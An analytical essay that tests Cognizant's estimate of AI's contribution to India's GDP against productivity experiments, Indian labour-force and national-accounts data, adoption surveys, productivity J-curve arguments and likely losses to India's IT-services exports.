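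In August 2025 METR began a second experiment, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks on which METR had disallowed AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more developers.

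Other research on programming shows the same gap between estimates and measurements. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of claims about AI-assisted programming from 2022 to 2026, found that workers or AI vendors reported the largest gains and independent researchers measured the smallest, with about 70 percentage points between the extremes. The review contrasts METR's trial with a study in which Anthropic's own staff reported a 50% gain. It attributes the whole difference to the method of measurement, since both groups used similar models. That conclusion is too strong, because Anthropic's engineers and METR's volunteers were also different people working on different software.

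Executives' estimates can also be too high. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*. On average, the executives reported a 1.8% rise in labour productivity for 2025, but the revenue growth they gave implied a rise of only 0.6%, according to the study's *AI Survey Appendix*.

Measurements can also understate the gains from AI at work. *Position* (2026) acknowledges that counts of output may miss better quality, less mental strain or a wider range of tasks. Some developers in METR's second experiment said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI. An Indian employee who says she is 15% more productive could be including better quality, which timing her work would not measure.

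Several experiments have measured gains as large as Cognizant's or larger. Becker and colleagues cite two trials in which AI reduced the time for set programming tasks by 21% and 56%, though the trial that found 56% used a simple exercise similar to much of the material on which AI models train. Customer support is closer to ordinary office work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet have it over the same period. Access to the assistant raised the number of customer problems that agents solved per hour by 15% on average.

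That result shows that a 15% gain is possible across a large group of workers in customer support, a major business in India. It does not confirm Cognizant's figure, even though the two numbers match. Support agents spend most of their day on one kind of task, and a company can count the problems they solve. Cognizant's respondents work in 10 industries and do many kinds of work. Much of that work is harder to count, and AI can't help with some of it. The gain also varied widely among support agents. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled gained little speed and their quality fell slightly. The gain from the same tool could therefore be well over 15% at a company full of new recruits and almost zero at a company full of veterans.

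If Cognizant based its dollar estimate on 15% and the true average among Indian users is 10%, the adoption range of $28–84 billion a year falls to about $19–56 billion. If newer tools have already raised the true average to 25%, the range rises to about $47–140 billion.

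## How many Indian workers could share in the gain

Only people who use AI at work can get the 15% gain. The closest figures to an adoption rate for India come from enterprises, where 74% of employees have completed AI training and executives estimate that 36% have access to AI tools. Enterprises employ only a small part of India's workforce.

### Training, access, adoption and deep use

A billing clerk at a large hospital counts as trained once she has completed a course on AI, and she has access once the hospital gives her a tool. She is an adopter if she uses AI in her work, whether through the hospital's tool or a free chatbot on her own phone, even if she only asks it to reword one email a month. For her output to change, she has to use it regularly, on tasks that fill a good part of her week.

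People don't go through these steps in a fixed order. Some employees finish a course but have no tool to practise on, and others use a free chatbot without any training. Cognizant's report on skills describes five stages towards making money from AI: awareness, skilling, adoption, productivity and return on investment. It doesn't include access as a stage, although if the executives are right, 64% of Indian employees lack it.

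If the 74% and 36% figures applied to the same employees, between 38% and 64% of them would have had training but no tool from their employer. The real share may be lower, because employees and executives can give different answers about the same thing. Worldwide, 56% of employees had completed AI training, according to Dhruvaraj, but in Cognizant's global survey 72% of senior executives said that fewer than half of their employees had received any in the past year. Some employees may have trained earlier or outside work, and others may be keener on AI than the colleagues their executives had in mind. If Cognizant had asked Indian employees whether they had AI tools, the result might well have been above 36%.

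The 36% is also imprecise. If the 75 executives' estimates typically differed from the average by 25 percentage points, the margin of error would be almost 6 points either way. And unless Cognizant weighted the answers by company size, an answer from a company with 2,000 staff counted as much as one from a company with 200,000.

Employees who have "completed AI training" may have had very little of it. In the global survey, 29% of employees had received less than 10 hours of training from their employer, and 60% less than 30 hours. About a third said their company's training had not equipped them to use AI in their work. More than half said they felt driven to look for training elsewhere, often at their own expense, so an employee can count as trained even if her employer gave her no course and no tool. India's figure is higher than the global one, perhaps because Indian companies train more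 of their staff or because more Indian workers pay for a course themselves.

Employees who have AI tools may not find them useful. In Cognizant's survey of 10,000 workers, 72% to 82% of each group, from the fastest adopters to the slowest, said their current AI tools did not meet their needs. Workers can still benefit from such tools, but they are less likely to build much of their work around them.

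### From large companies to the whole workforce

An average of 616 million people aged 15 and over were in work in India during 2025, according to the *Periodic Labour Force Survey (PLFS) Annual Report, 2025* (2026), for which the statistics ministry, MoSPI, surveyed about 270,000 households. Of these workers, 56.2% were self-employed and 20.2% were casual labourers. Only 23.6%, about 145 million people, had a regular wage or salary. Farming employed 43.0% of all workers.

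Regular jobs are much more common in urban areas than in rural ones. They made up 49.3% of urban employment and 16.1% of rural employment in April to June 2026, according to IANS's *India clocks increase in employment during April-June quarter* (2026).

The 616 million includes people who worked for as little as 30 days in the year. MoSPI's quarterly surveys classify people by what they did in the previous week, which gives a smaller workforce. IANS's *India records increase in employment during July-Sep quarter* (2026) reports that 52.7% of people aged 15 and over were in work, compared with 57.4% in the annual survey for 2025. Using the weekly count would reduce the total by about 8% and slightly raise the share of workers who have AI tools.

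Output per worker also differs greatly between sectors. The table combines the labour survey with value added from MoSPI's *Provisional Estimates of Annual Gross Domestic Product for 2025-26* (2026). Services appear as a single group because the two publications divide them differently.

| Sector | Share of workers | Share of value added | Value added per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, forestry and fishing | 43.0% | 18.0% | ₹214,000 |
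| Construction | 12.0% | 8.4% | ₹359,000 |
| Manufacturing | 12.1% | 14.8% | ₹626,000 |
| Services | 31.8% | 54.3% | ₹872,000 |
| Mining and utilities | 1.0% | 4.5% | ₹2.3 million |
| Whole economy | 100% | 100% | ₹511,000 |

The average service worker produces about four times as much as the average farm worker, and 1.7 times the national average. The figure for services is somewhat too high, because it includes the rental value of housing, which takes almost no labour to produce. The periods also differ slightly, since the labour survey covers calendar 2025 and the accounts cover April 2025 to March 2026. MoSPI's *National Accounts Statistics* (2026) later lowered GDP for 2025–26, but by only 0.3% at current prices.

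If all 145 million regular employees had the same access to AI as staff at the enterprises in Cognizant's estimate, the same 36% share would come to only 52 million people, or 8.5% of all workers. The actual share is probably lower, because regular employees include drivers, security guards, factory hands and assistants in small shops, few of whom are likely to get an AI tool from their employer.

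Their share of output would be larger than 8.5%, since employers tend to give AI tools to people in relatively productive jobs. If each produces 1.7 times the national average, as the typical service worker does, they account for about 14.5% of output. Earnings also suggest that regular employees produce more than most workers. In 2025, men with regular jobs earned an average of ₹24,217 a month, while self-employed men earned ₹17,914. The gap was much wider among women, who averaged ₹18,353 in regular jobs and ₹6,374 in self-employment.

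EY's *The AIdea of India 2025* estimates that AI will affect a narrower group of 38 million employees, or 6.2% of India's workers. The 2.61% productivity gain that EY expects by 2030 applies only to the organised sector, which is roughly registered companies and public bodies and leaves out most farms, street stalls and family workshops.

EY's 2.61% is consistent with Cognizant's 15% because it is an average over a whole sector, including people whose work AI hardly changes, while Cognizant's figure is an average among employees who answered a survey about AI. A 15% gain in 17% of the organised sector's work would raise the sector's productivity by about 2.6%. EY made its estimate when AI systems were much weaker, so AI could affect more than 38 million employees by 2030.

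The next table estimates how much both groups could add to GDP. It assumes that everyone with access uses AI and gains 15%, that all of the gain becomes output, and that GDP is $4.15 trillion. The last column also assumes output per worker of three times the national average, because people in the jobs most exposed to AI probably produce more than the typical service worker.

| | All regular employees | EY's 38 million |
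|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 145 million | 38 million |
| People with access, at 36% | 52 million | 14 million |
| Share of all Indian workers | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Output per person, relative to the national average | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| Share of India's output | 14.5% | 6.7% |
| Largest possible addition to GDP | $90 billion a year | $41 billion a year |

In the broad case, reaching Cognizant's $28 billion would require about 31% of workers' gains to become output, and reaching $84 billion would require 93%. In the narrow case, $28 billion would require about 68%, and $84 billion would be impossible if 36% of people had access to AI. If all 38 million people used AI, the maximum would rise to about $115 billion, and reaching $84 billion would require 73% of the gain to become output.

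### Other surveys of AI use at work

Other surveys suggest that many more office workers use AI than the 36% figure implies. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI, surveyed 11,749 people in India and other countries for its *AI at Work* (2026). Among "frontline" employees, BCG's term for white-collar staff who don't manage anyone, 74% used AI regularly. The share was up 23 percentage points from a year earlier, according to BCG's *AI reshaping jobs faster than companies reshaping work* (2026). This 74% is unrelated to Cognizant's 74%, which is about training.

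BCG's figure is for all the countries together, and India's could be higher or lower. It is also consistent with 36% of a whole company's employees having access. If half of a manufacturer's employees do office work, 74% of those office workers use AI and nobody on the factory floor does, then 37% of all its employees use AI. Cognizant's executives may have been counting all their employees, including nurses, machine operators and shop assistants.

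Fewer people use AI in a way that could change their output. In BCG's survey, 74% of frontline employees used AI regularly, and 42% of those users said it saved them at least a full workday a week. Together, these figures imply that about 31% of all frontline employees saved that much time. Even this may be too high, because it relies on workers' own estimates, and only a small group of the US users in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* saved as much.

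Employers may also know too little about what their staff do with AI. Microsoft, which sells AI tools to companies, compared how capable its respondents were with AI to how ready their organisations were to use it, and its *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* concludes that employees are often ahead. The European public sector workers surveyed by Esnaashari and colleagues were also ahead of their organisations. If the same is true of Indian office workers, the executives' figure of 36% is probably lower than actual adoption.

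Indian executives seem eager to catch up. *Is India ready for agentic AI*, EY's survey of 200 Indian enterprises, described their mood as one of "ambition and impatience", with executives wanting to move faster to gain productivity. EY contrasted this with a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, which reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots failed. EY, like Cognizant, advises companies on AI and benefits when they are impatient to buy it. Executives can also be impatient because few of their staff have the tools yet, so EY's finding is better evidence of where access is heading than of how many workers have it now.

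### Phones and free tools

Most Indian workers, about 346 million people, are self-employed, so figures for employer access to AI don't include them. They will mostly get access to AI through their phones. A shopkeeper can ask a free chatbot to draft a message to a supplier, and a farmer can photograph a diseased leaf and ask what to spray. Neither has to wait for a company to approve a budget or run a training course.

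India is well placed for this kind of adoption. 4G coverage is wide and mobile data is cheap, according to research by the Ayre Think Tank described in Prokerala's *AI could add $79 billion to India's economy in a decade*. Nearly 89% of young Indians were looking to use AI for education or work within the next year, and more than 60% felt confident managing their interactions with it. The research consultancy Public First reports that India already has more mobile AI users than any other country.

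Small gains would matter if enough workers had them. Farming produces about 18% of India's value added. If AI on phones helped farmers raise half of that output by 2%, through better timing or fewer lost crops, it would add about $7.5 billion a year to a $4.15 trillion economy. That is more than a quarter of Cognizant's lower figure, and it would come from people who were probably not in its survey of enterprise employees.

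But India's lead in mobile users partly reflects its population of about 1.4 billion. Even 100 million users would be only 7% of the population, and many of them may use AI for schoolwork or entertainment. Planning to use AI within a year is also much easier than changing how you work. According to the Ayre research, only about two-thirds of young people own a mobile phone, which leaves roughly 127 million of the 382 million Indians aged 15 to 29 without their own.

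Much of the work, such as bricklaying, is also hard to speed up with a chatbot. Farming and construction together employ 55% of workers. Formal training of any kind is rare outside large companies. MoSPI found that only 4.2% of people aged 15 to 59 had received, or were receiving, formal vocational or technical training, while 74% of the employees in Cognizant's survey had completed a course on AI.

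Free tools have limits in offices too. A bank clerk can use one to improve the wording of a letter, but it has no connection to the bank's loan records, and her employer may forbid her to paste customers' details into it. Without a tool from the bank, she can adopt AI and still do most of her job as before, so employees who bring their own AI to work raise the adoption rate more than output.

India's workforce is also not moving quickly into the kind of company that Cognizant surveyed. The share of workers with regular jobs rose from 22.4% in 2024 to 23.6% in 2025, though MoSPI redesigned its survey between the two years and warns that the results may not be strictly comparable. Meanwhile, small unincorporated businesses outside farming have been adding jobs rapidly. They employed about 137 million people in April to June 2026, most of them self-employed, according to Business Today's *India’s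 jobs market* (2026). IANS's *India’s informal sector clocks 17 pc rise in employment in July-Sep* (2026) reports that their employment in the following quarter was 17% higher than a year earlier.

AI adoption in Indian offices may already be well above 36% and could keep rising quickly as employers buy more tools. Among farmers, builders and small traders, adoption is likely to be slower and to bring smaller gains per person. If Cognizant's $84 billion estimate is based on 30% of the whole workforce adopting AI, about 185 million people would have to adopt it, 40 million more than India has regular employees.

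## Why companies see little of the gain in their accounts

In Cognizant's Indian survey, 97% of employees said that AI had made them more productive, but few executives could see the benefit in their company's results. According to Dhruvaraj, 35% of the executives had seen higher workforce productivity, but 84% had seen no reduction in costs and 91% no effect on revenue. Even at the low end of the margins of error for a sample of 75 executives, about three-quarters would have seen no reduction in costs and more than four-fifths no effect on revenue.

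Companies in richer countries give similar answers. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) cites research finding that firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia use generative AI widely but perceive little effect on employment or productivity.

Employees and executives may both be right, because employees are describing their own work and executives the whole company's. If 36% of a company's staff have AI tools and can do their work in 13% less time, the company needs 4.7% fewer hours in total. Cognizant assumes in its global research that large companies spend a quarter of their revenue on labour. The saving would then be worth at most 1.2% of revenue before the cost of the tools, which is small enough for an ordinary pay rise to hide.

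Many executives also cannot trace AI's effect on their accounts. *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment* (Mills, 2026) reports a survey of 2,005 executives in 17 industries by Genpact, which runs back-office work for large businesses. Only 15% said their organisation had fully connected its AI investments to specific profit-and-loss outcomes. In Cognizant's global survey, 60% of leaders said they had formally linked AI spending to business value, so the answer depends heavily on how strict the question is. Executives who report seeing no effect on revenue can't know that there was none unless they have such a link.

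Revenue matters more than costs for an estimate of GDP, because a company contributes to GDP through its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. If it dismisses 5% of its staff and sells as much as before, its profit rises but its value added stays the same. The country produces more only when the dismissed workers produce something elsewhere. GDP can also rise while revenue stays flat. If competition forces a company to cut its prices by 5% as its output grows by 5%, it earns about the same, but its customers get more and statisticians should count the increase. The 91% is therefore a sign that little of the gain has become output so far, but it doesn't prove that none has.

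### Where a saved hour goes

How much of workers' gains becomes output (the pass-through) depends on what they do with the time they save. Suppose an office in Pune processes invoices for other companies, which pay it a fee for each one. Its ten clerks work 400 hours a week and process 4,000 invoices. An AI tool then makes them 15% more productive, so the same invoices take about 348 hours and the clerks have 52 hours left over. In that time they could process another 600 invoices, but they might spend it like this:

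| What the clerks do with the time | Hours a week | Effect on the office's income |
|---|---|---|
| Process invoices for a new client | 13 | 150 more fees |
| Check the AI tool's work | 12 | None |
| Wait for warehouses to confirm deliveries | 14 | None |
| Answer suppliers' questions more carefully | 8 | None, unless clients will pay more for it |
| Take breaks or work more slowly | 5 | None |

A clerk could correctly tell Cognizant that she now processes invoices 15% faster. But the clerks process only 150 of a possible 600 extra invoices, so pass-through is 25% and the office's income rises by less than 4%. Its income would not have risen at all if the office hadn't found a new client. Nor would it have risen if clients paid a fixed monthly fee, at least until their contracts came up for renewal.

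The 14 hours of waiting are a bottleneck, which limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. Sanjeev Vohra, Genpact's chief technology and innovation officer, makes the same point about supplier payments. One department raises an order, an employee confirms that the goods have arrived, and a finance team checks the documents before it pays. If AI speeds up only the finance team's work, suppliers still have to wait for the other steps.

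A Danish survey suggests that workers spend little of the time AI saves them idle. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people at 7,000 Danish workplaces in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are especially likely to affect, including accountants, office clerks, software developers and teachers. Of those who used chatbots, 85% said they used the saved time for other tasks, and about 30% said they spent more time on the tasks that AI had sped up. Fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure, though people may not like to admit it.

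Some of the "other tasks" exist only because of AI. At workplaces that encouraged AI use, supplied a chatbot or gave training, about 17% of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks. Across all workplaces, about 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of AI's output or making sure people used it properly. Another 26% involved fitting AI into how the workplace operated. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% also reported new work, most of it monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

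Companies often have a plan for the time AI saves but struggle to carry it out. In Genpact's survey, 77% of executives said their organisation had a defined approach to redeploying saved time, but 46% said difficulty redeploying it kept them from realising measurable value, making this the most commonly cited obstacle. "Freed time is not freed capacity until someone owns where it goes," Elena Christopher, the lead author of Genpact's report, told Newsweek. Genpact earns money by reorganising this kind of work and sponsored a Newsweek webinar on the subject, which Mills's article advertises. Its result still fits the Indian answers well, since executives who can't put the saved time to use would see neither lower costs nor higher revenue.

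### Cognizant's explanation

Cognizant concedes in *New frontiers, new frictions* that "productivity data remains flat" at a macroeconomic level, but it maintains that AI works and companies are using it badly. It made this argument at length in June 2026 in *Closing the AI execution gap*, its report on 1,100 senior business leaders.

Cognizant asked the leaders to rate 10 parts of their company's technology, such as data quality and computing power. It classed a company as "mature" if its average rating was above the median. It also divided companies by their largest AI investment. "Focused" companies spent most on technology infrastructure or on building and customising AI platforms, and "broad" companies spent most on something else, such as product development or recruitment. Cognizant then scored each of the four resulting groups by the average gain its leaders reported in worker productivity,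 business productivity, revenue and costs.

Mature, focused companies scored 13.2%, and immature, broad companies scored 9.7%. Cognizant calls this a 31% difference, which matches the gap divided by the midpoint of the two scores, but 13.2 is 36% more than 9.7. In the best group, 70% of leaders said they were already seeing some results, compared with 42% in the worst.

Cognizant put the value of closing this gap at $4.7 trillion a year across the Global 2000. It multiplied the difference between the best and worst groups on each measure by the companies' combined revenue or costs. Cognizant doesn't give the base it used for business productivity, but using the companies' total costs of $48 trillion reproduces its result.

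| Measure | Gap between best and worst groups | Base | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.2 points | $52 trillion in revenue | $1.1 trillion |
| Costs | 2.9 points | $48 trillion in costs | $1.4 trillion |
| Worker productivity | 5.8 points | $13 trillion in labour costs | $0.8 trillion |
| Business productivity | 3.0 points | $48 trillion (inferred) | $1.4 trillion |
| Total | | | $4.7 trillion |

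The rows overlap, so a company that makes its staff more productive and then cuts its wage bill could appear in three of them. Cognizant acknowledges this in a footnote and says the true value probably lies between $2.5 trillion (revenue and costs alone) and $4.7 trillion, the figure its press release led with.

A larger problem is that Cognizant applied the whole gap to every company in the Global 2000, as if all of them were in the worst group, though companies already in the best group have no gap to close. If the four groups were equally large, the average company would score only 1.5 points below the best group, and the $4.7 trillion would fall to about $2 trillion. Cognizant also asked leaders about gains they had achieved or anticipated, so part of the "unrealized" value is a difference in executives' optimism. It would also be wrong to add the total to world GDP, because one company's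 cost saving is often another company's lost sale.

Cognizant's evidence on abandoned projects is mixed too. Among companies with immature technology, 32% of the broad investors had paused or dropped an AI deployment, against 20% of the focused ones, which supports its advice. But among companies with mature technology, the focused investors had stopped more projects than the broad ones. Cognizant suggests this is because they experiment more and give up on failures sooner. If so, some of the 37% of Indian executives who paused or stopped projects may also have been managing AI well.

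Better evidence that management matters comes from Denmark. Where employers did nothing about chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained people to use it, 93% had used one and 28% did so daily. In those workplaces, 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people in the same occupations and of similar age and experience, so differences between the workers are less likely to explain the gap. Microsoft reports that organisational factors, such as culture and support from managers, account for twice as much of AI's reported impact as individual effort does.

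Genpact's survey also appears to support Cognizant, but the way Genpact ranked organisations weakens the evidence. Among the 17% that it classed as AI "Leaders", nearly half had fully connected AI's value to their profit and loss, compared with 7% of the rest. Genpact had just added the realisation of value to its ranking criteria, so Leaders were bound to do better on a measure like this.

### The productivity J-curve

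Other economists expect the gains to reach company accounts, but only after several years. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. According to research on that period, companies that invested heavily in information technology became more productive only when they also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

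Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in 2021. A company that adopts a major new technology has to invest in training, cleaner data, redesigned processes and other things that accountants mostly don't record as assets. This work takes paid hours but produces no extra output at first, so the company's measured productivity falls or stalls. Later the company benefits from these investments without having to repeat them, and measured productivity rises above its old level, which gives the graph its J shape.

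Suppose the clerks in the Pune office spend 60 of their 400 weekly hours on courses and on setting up the AI tool. They each process invoices 15% faster, but in the remaining 340 hours they process about 3,910, 2% fewer than before. An executive who judged the tool at that point would report no benefit and might stop the project. Once the set-up was finished, the same clerks could process up to 4,600 a week.

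Such a delay occurred at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within 12 months using AI. The company measured progress by how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer got accepted. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, but the company only reached its target in the tenth month. Developers produced about 12% more when they started using AI, and their output then grew as they used it more.

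Only part of the doubling was due to AI. He and colleagues attributed an increase of about 46% to AI when they compared each developer who used it with co-workers in the same month. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate was not statistically significant. The company was also unusually well placed to gain, since it did not limit its developers' use of AI tools.

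The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the extra code created a bottleneck in review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68% as the company turned to automated reviews. The share of changes later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues did not study whether customers paid more for the software, so even this gain might not have appeared in the company's revenue.

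The tools were expensive as well. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month per developer. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold, to about $19. In India, $856 is roughly three times the average monthly earnings of a man with a regular job, though software developers earn much more. Companies that use AI less would pay far less, but these figures help explain how workers can become faster without lowering a company's costs.

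### Gains that shrink or never existed

Companies may also see little gain because the gain is small. Workers may overestimate how much AI helps them, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. Even a real gain on one task may add almost nothing to what a company sells, and more time would not change that.

The results for Danish workers seem to support this view. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official records of pay and working hours up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and compared how earnings had changed for chatbot users and non-users. Users earned more than similar non-users, but they had already done so before the launch. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily, people who said they saved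 over an hour a day, and people whose employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied the tools and provided training. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at the same rates as other workplaces.

This helps explain why 84% of Indian executives saw no reduction in costs, since a company that employs the same people for the same hours and pay has the same wage bill. The study provides less evidence about output. Its financial records for companies ended in 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard could not test whether companies that adopted chatbots produced or sold more. The study also covers the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which were far less capable than current AI systems. An earlier version was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Humlum and Vestergaard chose a new title that puts more weight on changes inside workplaces, and they now suggest that some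 companies may be in the dip of a J-curve.

At least some of the gains on individual tasks are real. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and another large company gave an early AI coding assistant to some of their developers. Across 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a margin of error of about 20 points. The trials counted completed tasks rather than relying on developers' own estimates.

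*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines what happens to such gains afterwards. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might have been using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from those that complete a line of code to agents that work on their own.

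| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer saves) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions of software) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, so about 17% of the increase in commits carried through to releases. This is close to the middle of the 9% to 28% pass-through that Cognizant's range implies if 36% of the workforce adopts AI. The match is only suggestive, because releases vary in size and value. If the increase is measured in lines of code instead of commits, less than 2% of it carried through to releases.

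Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, so one can replace the other only to a small extent. In a single stage of production where the two inputs start out equally important, doubling the AI input raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%, because the human work becomes the limit. Companies could get past that limit by reorganising the work or by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

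More of the gain disappeared after release. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and on SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose in all four, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. Neither result covers software that companies build for their own use or for business clients, which is a large part of what India's technology industry produces.

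There is strong evidence that AI speeds up software work and that much of the gain is lost before it reaches customers. Reviews and approvals also slow work in banks, hospitals and insurance companies, so much of the gain may well be lost there too. But AI has advanced furthest in software, and the initial gains in other fields could be smaller.

### How to tell a delay from an absence

In Cognizant's global survey, 41% of leaders said they did not expect AI to improve business productivity for years, and they may be right. But the J-curve can explain any disappointing result if the delay it predicts has no end date. To test it, researchers would have to look for changes that should appear before the revenue does.

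If companies are in the dip, those that began reorganising earlier should be ahead of those that began later, and their lead should grow. The Danish workers who were already using chatbots in 2023 had no such lead in earnings a year later, though one more year may not be enough. A study of Indian companies could test this more directly by comparing output per hour instead of pay.

After a year or two, companies should spend less time training staff and setting up AI tools, but they may always have to check AI's output. If checking still takes up most of the saved hours once the set-up is finished, the gains were smaller than workers thought.

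If the bottleneck in software is temporary, releases and the use of new apps should start to catch up with the amount of code. If code keeps multiplying while releases stay 30% higher, the bottleneck is lasting. Cognizant could run a similar check by asking the 28 or so Indian executives who paused or stopped projects whether they later restarted them, and what had changed.

Improvements in AI complicate all of these tests. If Indian companies report higher revenue in 2028, they may have finished reorganising or just bought better tools. Researchers could separate the two by comparing companies that use the same tools but reorganised at different times. He and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of new models and found that AI users did not gain more than other developers after any of three major releases. But by the last release only 36 developers still worked without AI, too few for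 a reliable comparison.

Repeating Cognizant's survey would reliably detect a change only if the change were large or the sample bigger. About 9% of the 75 executives reported some effect on revenue. In a survey of another 75 next year, about 21% would have to report one before the rise was unlikely to be due to chance.

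## Whether the estimate counts losses as well as gains

A gross effect counts only the gains from AI, while a net effect also subtracts the losses. If AI let Indian banks, hospitals and shops produce $50 billion more a year but cost Indian software exporters $20 billion in sales, the gross effect would be $50 billion and GDP would rise by the net effect, $30 billion.

Cognizant's estimate of $28 billion to $84 billion a year probably counts gains without subtracting losses, but nobody can confirm this without the company's method. Dhruvaraj mentions no deduction for lost sales or lost jobs. The conditions Cognizant attached to the estimate, that adoption widens and that gains become output, both concern gains. Cognizant's global report on skills, which may draw on the same survey, contains no GDP calculation to compare with the estimate.

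Pass-through can only shrink a gain. At 0%, workers' gains add nothing to GDP, whereas an exporter that loses foreign customers because of AI leaves GDP lower than it would otherwise have been. Cognizant may still have chosen a low pass-through to allow for some losses.

### Lost export revenue

India is unusually exposed to this kind of loss because it sells so much technology work abroad. *India's Technology Services* (2026), a report by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, puts the industry's annual revenue at about $265 billion and its contribution at nearly 7% of GDP. About $40 billion of the revenue comes from customers in India and roughly $225 billion from exports, almost 60% of which go to the United States.

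The 7% appears to be the industry's revenue divided by GDP, since its revenue of $265 billion is 7% of India's 2024 GDP of $3.76 trillion. GDP counts only value added, so its true share is smaller.

Suppose an American insurer pays a company in Bengaluru $40 an hour for 1,000 hours of programming a month, or $40,000. If AI makes the programmers 15% more productive, they finish the same work in about 870 hours, and the insurer pays about $34,800. The programmers could truthfully tell Cognizant that they are 15% more productive, even though India earns 13% less from the contract.

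If the customer were an Indian insurer, its value added would rise by the amount the software company lost, and India's GDP would stay the same. With an American customer, the saving goes to the United States.

Many Indian IT companies charge by the hour, under "time and materials" contracts. According to ANI's *IT Sector Growth Muted in Q2FY27* (2026), the brokerage Kotak Institutional Equities found that AI was reducing the effort billed under these contracts and adding to the pressure on prices. If every exporter passed on a 15% productivity gain to clients through lower bills, and clients ordered no extra work, India's technology exports would fall by about $29 billion a year, slightly more than the low end of Cognizant's range.

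The table shows how far revenue would have to fall to cancel each end of the range.

| Gain to offset | Fall in all revenue ($265 billion), treating revenue as value added | Fall in exports ($225 billion) through lower prices | Fall in exports through lost orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28 billion | 11% | 12% | 18% |
| $84 billion | 32% | 37% | 53% |

The second column is the simplest calculation, but it includes sales within India. The last two columns exclude those sales and differ in how much of the lost revenue they count as lost value added. When an exporter cuts its prices, it still needs the same software, travel and office space, so the whole loss comes out of its value added. When it loses orders, it can buy less, so only part of the loss comes out of its value added. The last column assumes, for illustration, that 70 cents of each dollar of revenue is value added.

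A 12% fall would be severe for an industry that, according to NITI Aayog, is still growing by 4% to 5% a year. But India could lose even if exports keep growing, because a net effect compares the economy with what it would have been without AI. If exports grow by 4% a year instead of 7%, roughly the industry's pace from 2022 to 2024, after five years they will be about $42 billion a year lower than at the faster rate. If AI causes only one percentage point of that slowdown, the loss from AI is about $14 billion a year.

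AI is unlikely to be responsible for all three. NITI Aayog also blames economic uncertainty, stronger competition, tighter visa rules and changes in tariffs.

### Recent results from Indian IT companies

The investment bank Nomura expects price cuts due to AI to lower Indian IT companies' revenue by about 3% to 4% in the financial year to March 2027, according to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026). A loss of that share of the industry's $225 billion of exports would be $7 billion to $9 billion, which is between a quarter and a third of Cognizant's low figure and about a tenth of its high one. The actual loss would be smaller, because the companies Nomura follows earn only part of that revenue.

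Analysts disagree about how long the pressure will last. Nomura thinks it could begin to ease within two to three quarters. webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) reports that the brokerage Systematix expects that AI could push down prices for traditional services further in the near to medium term, even as demand for AI projects grows. Systematix's view seems more likely while AI tools keep improving, since clients can ask for another discount each time they renew a contract.

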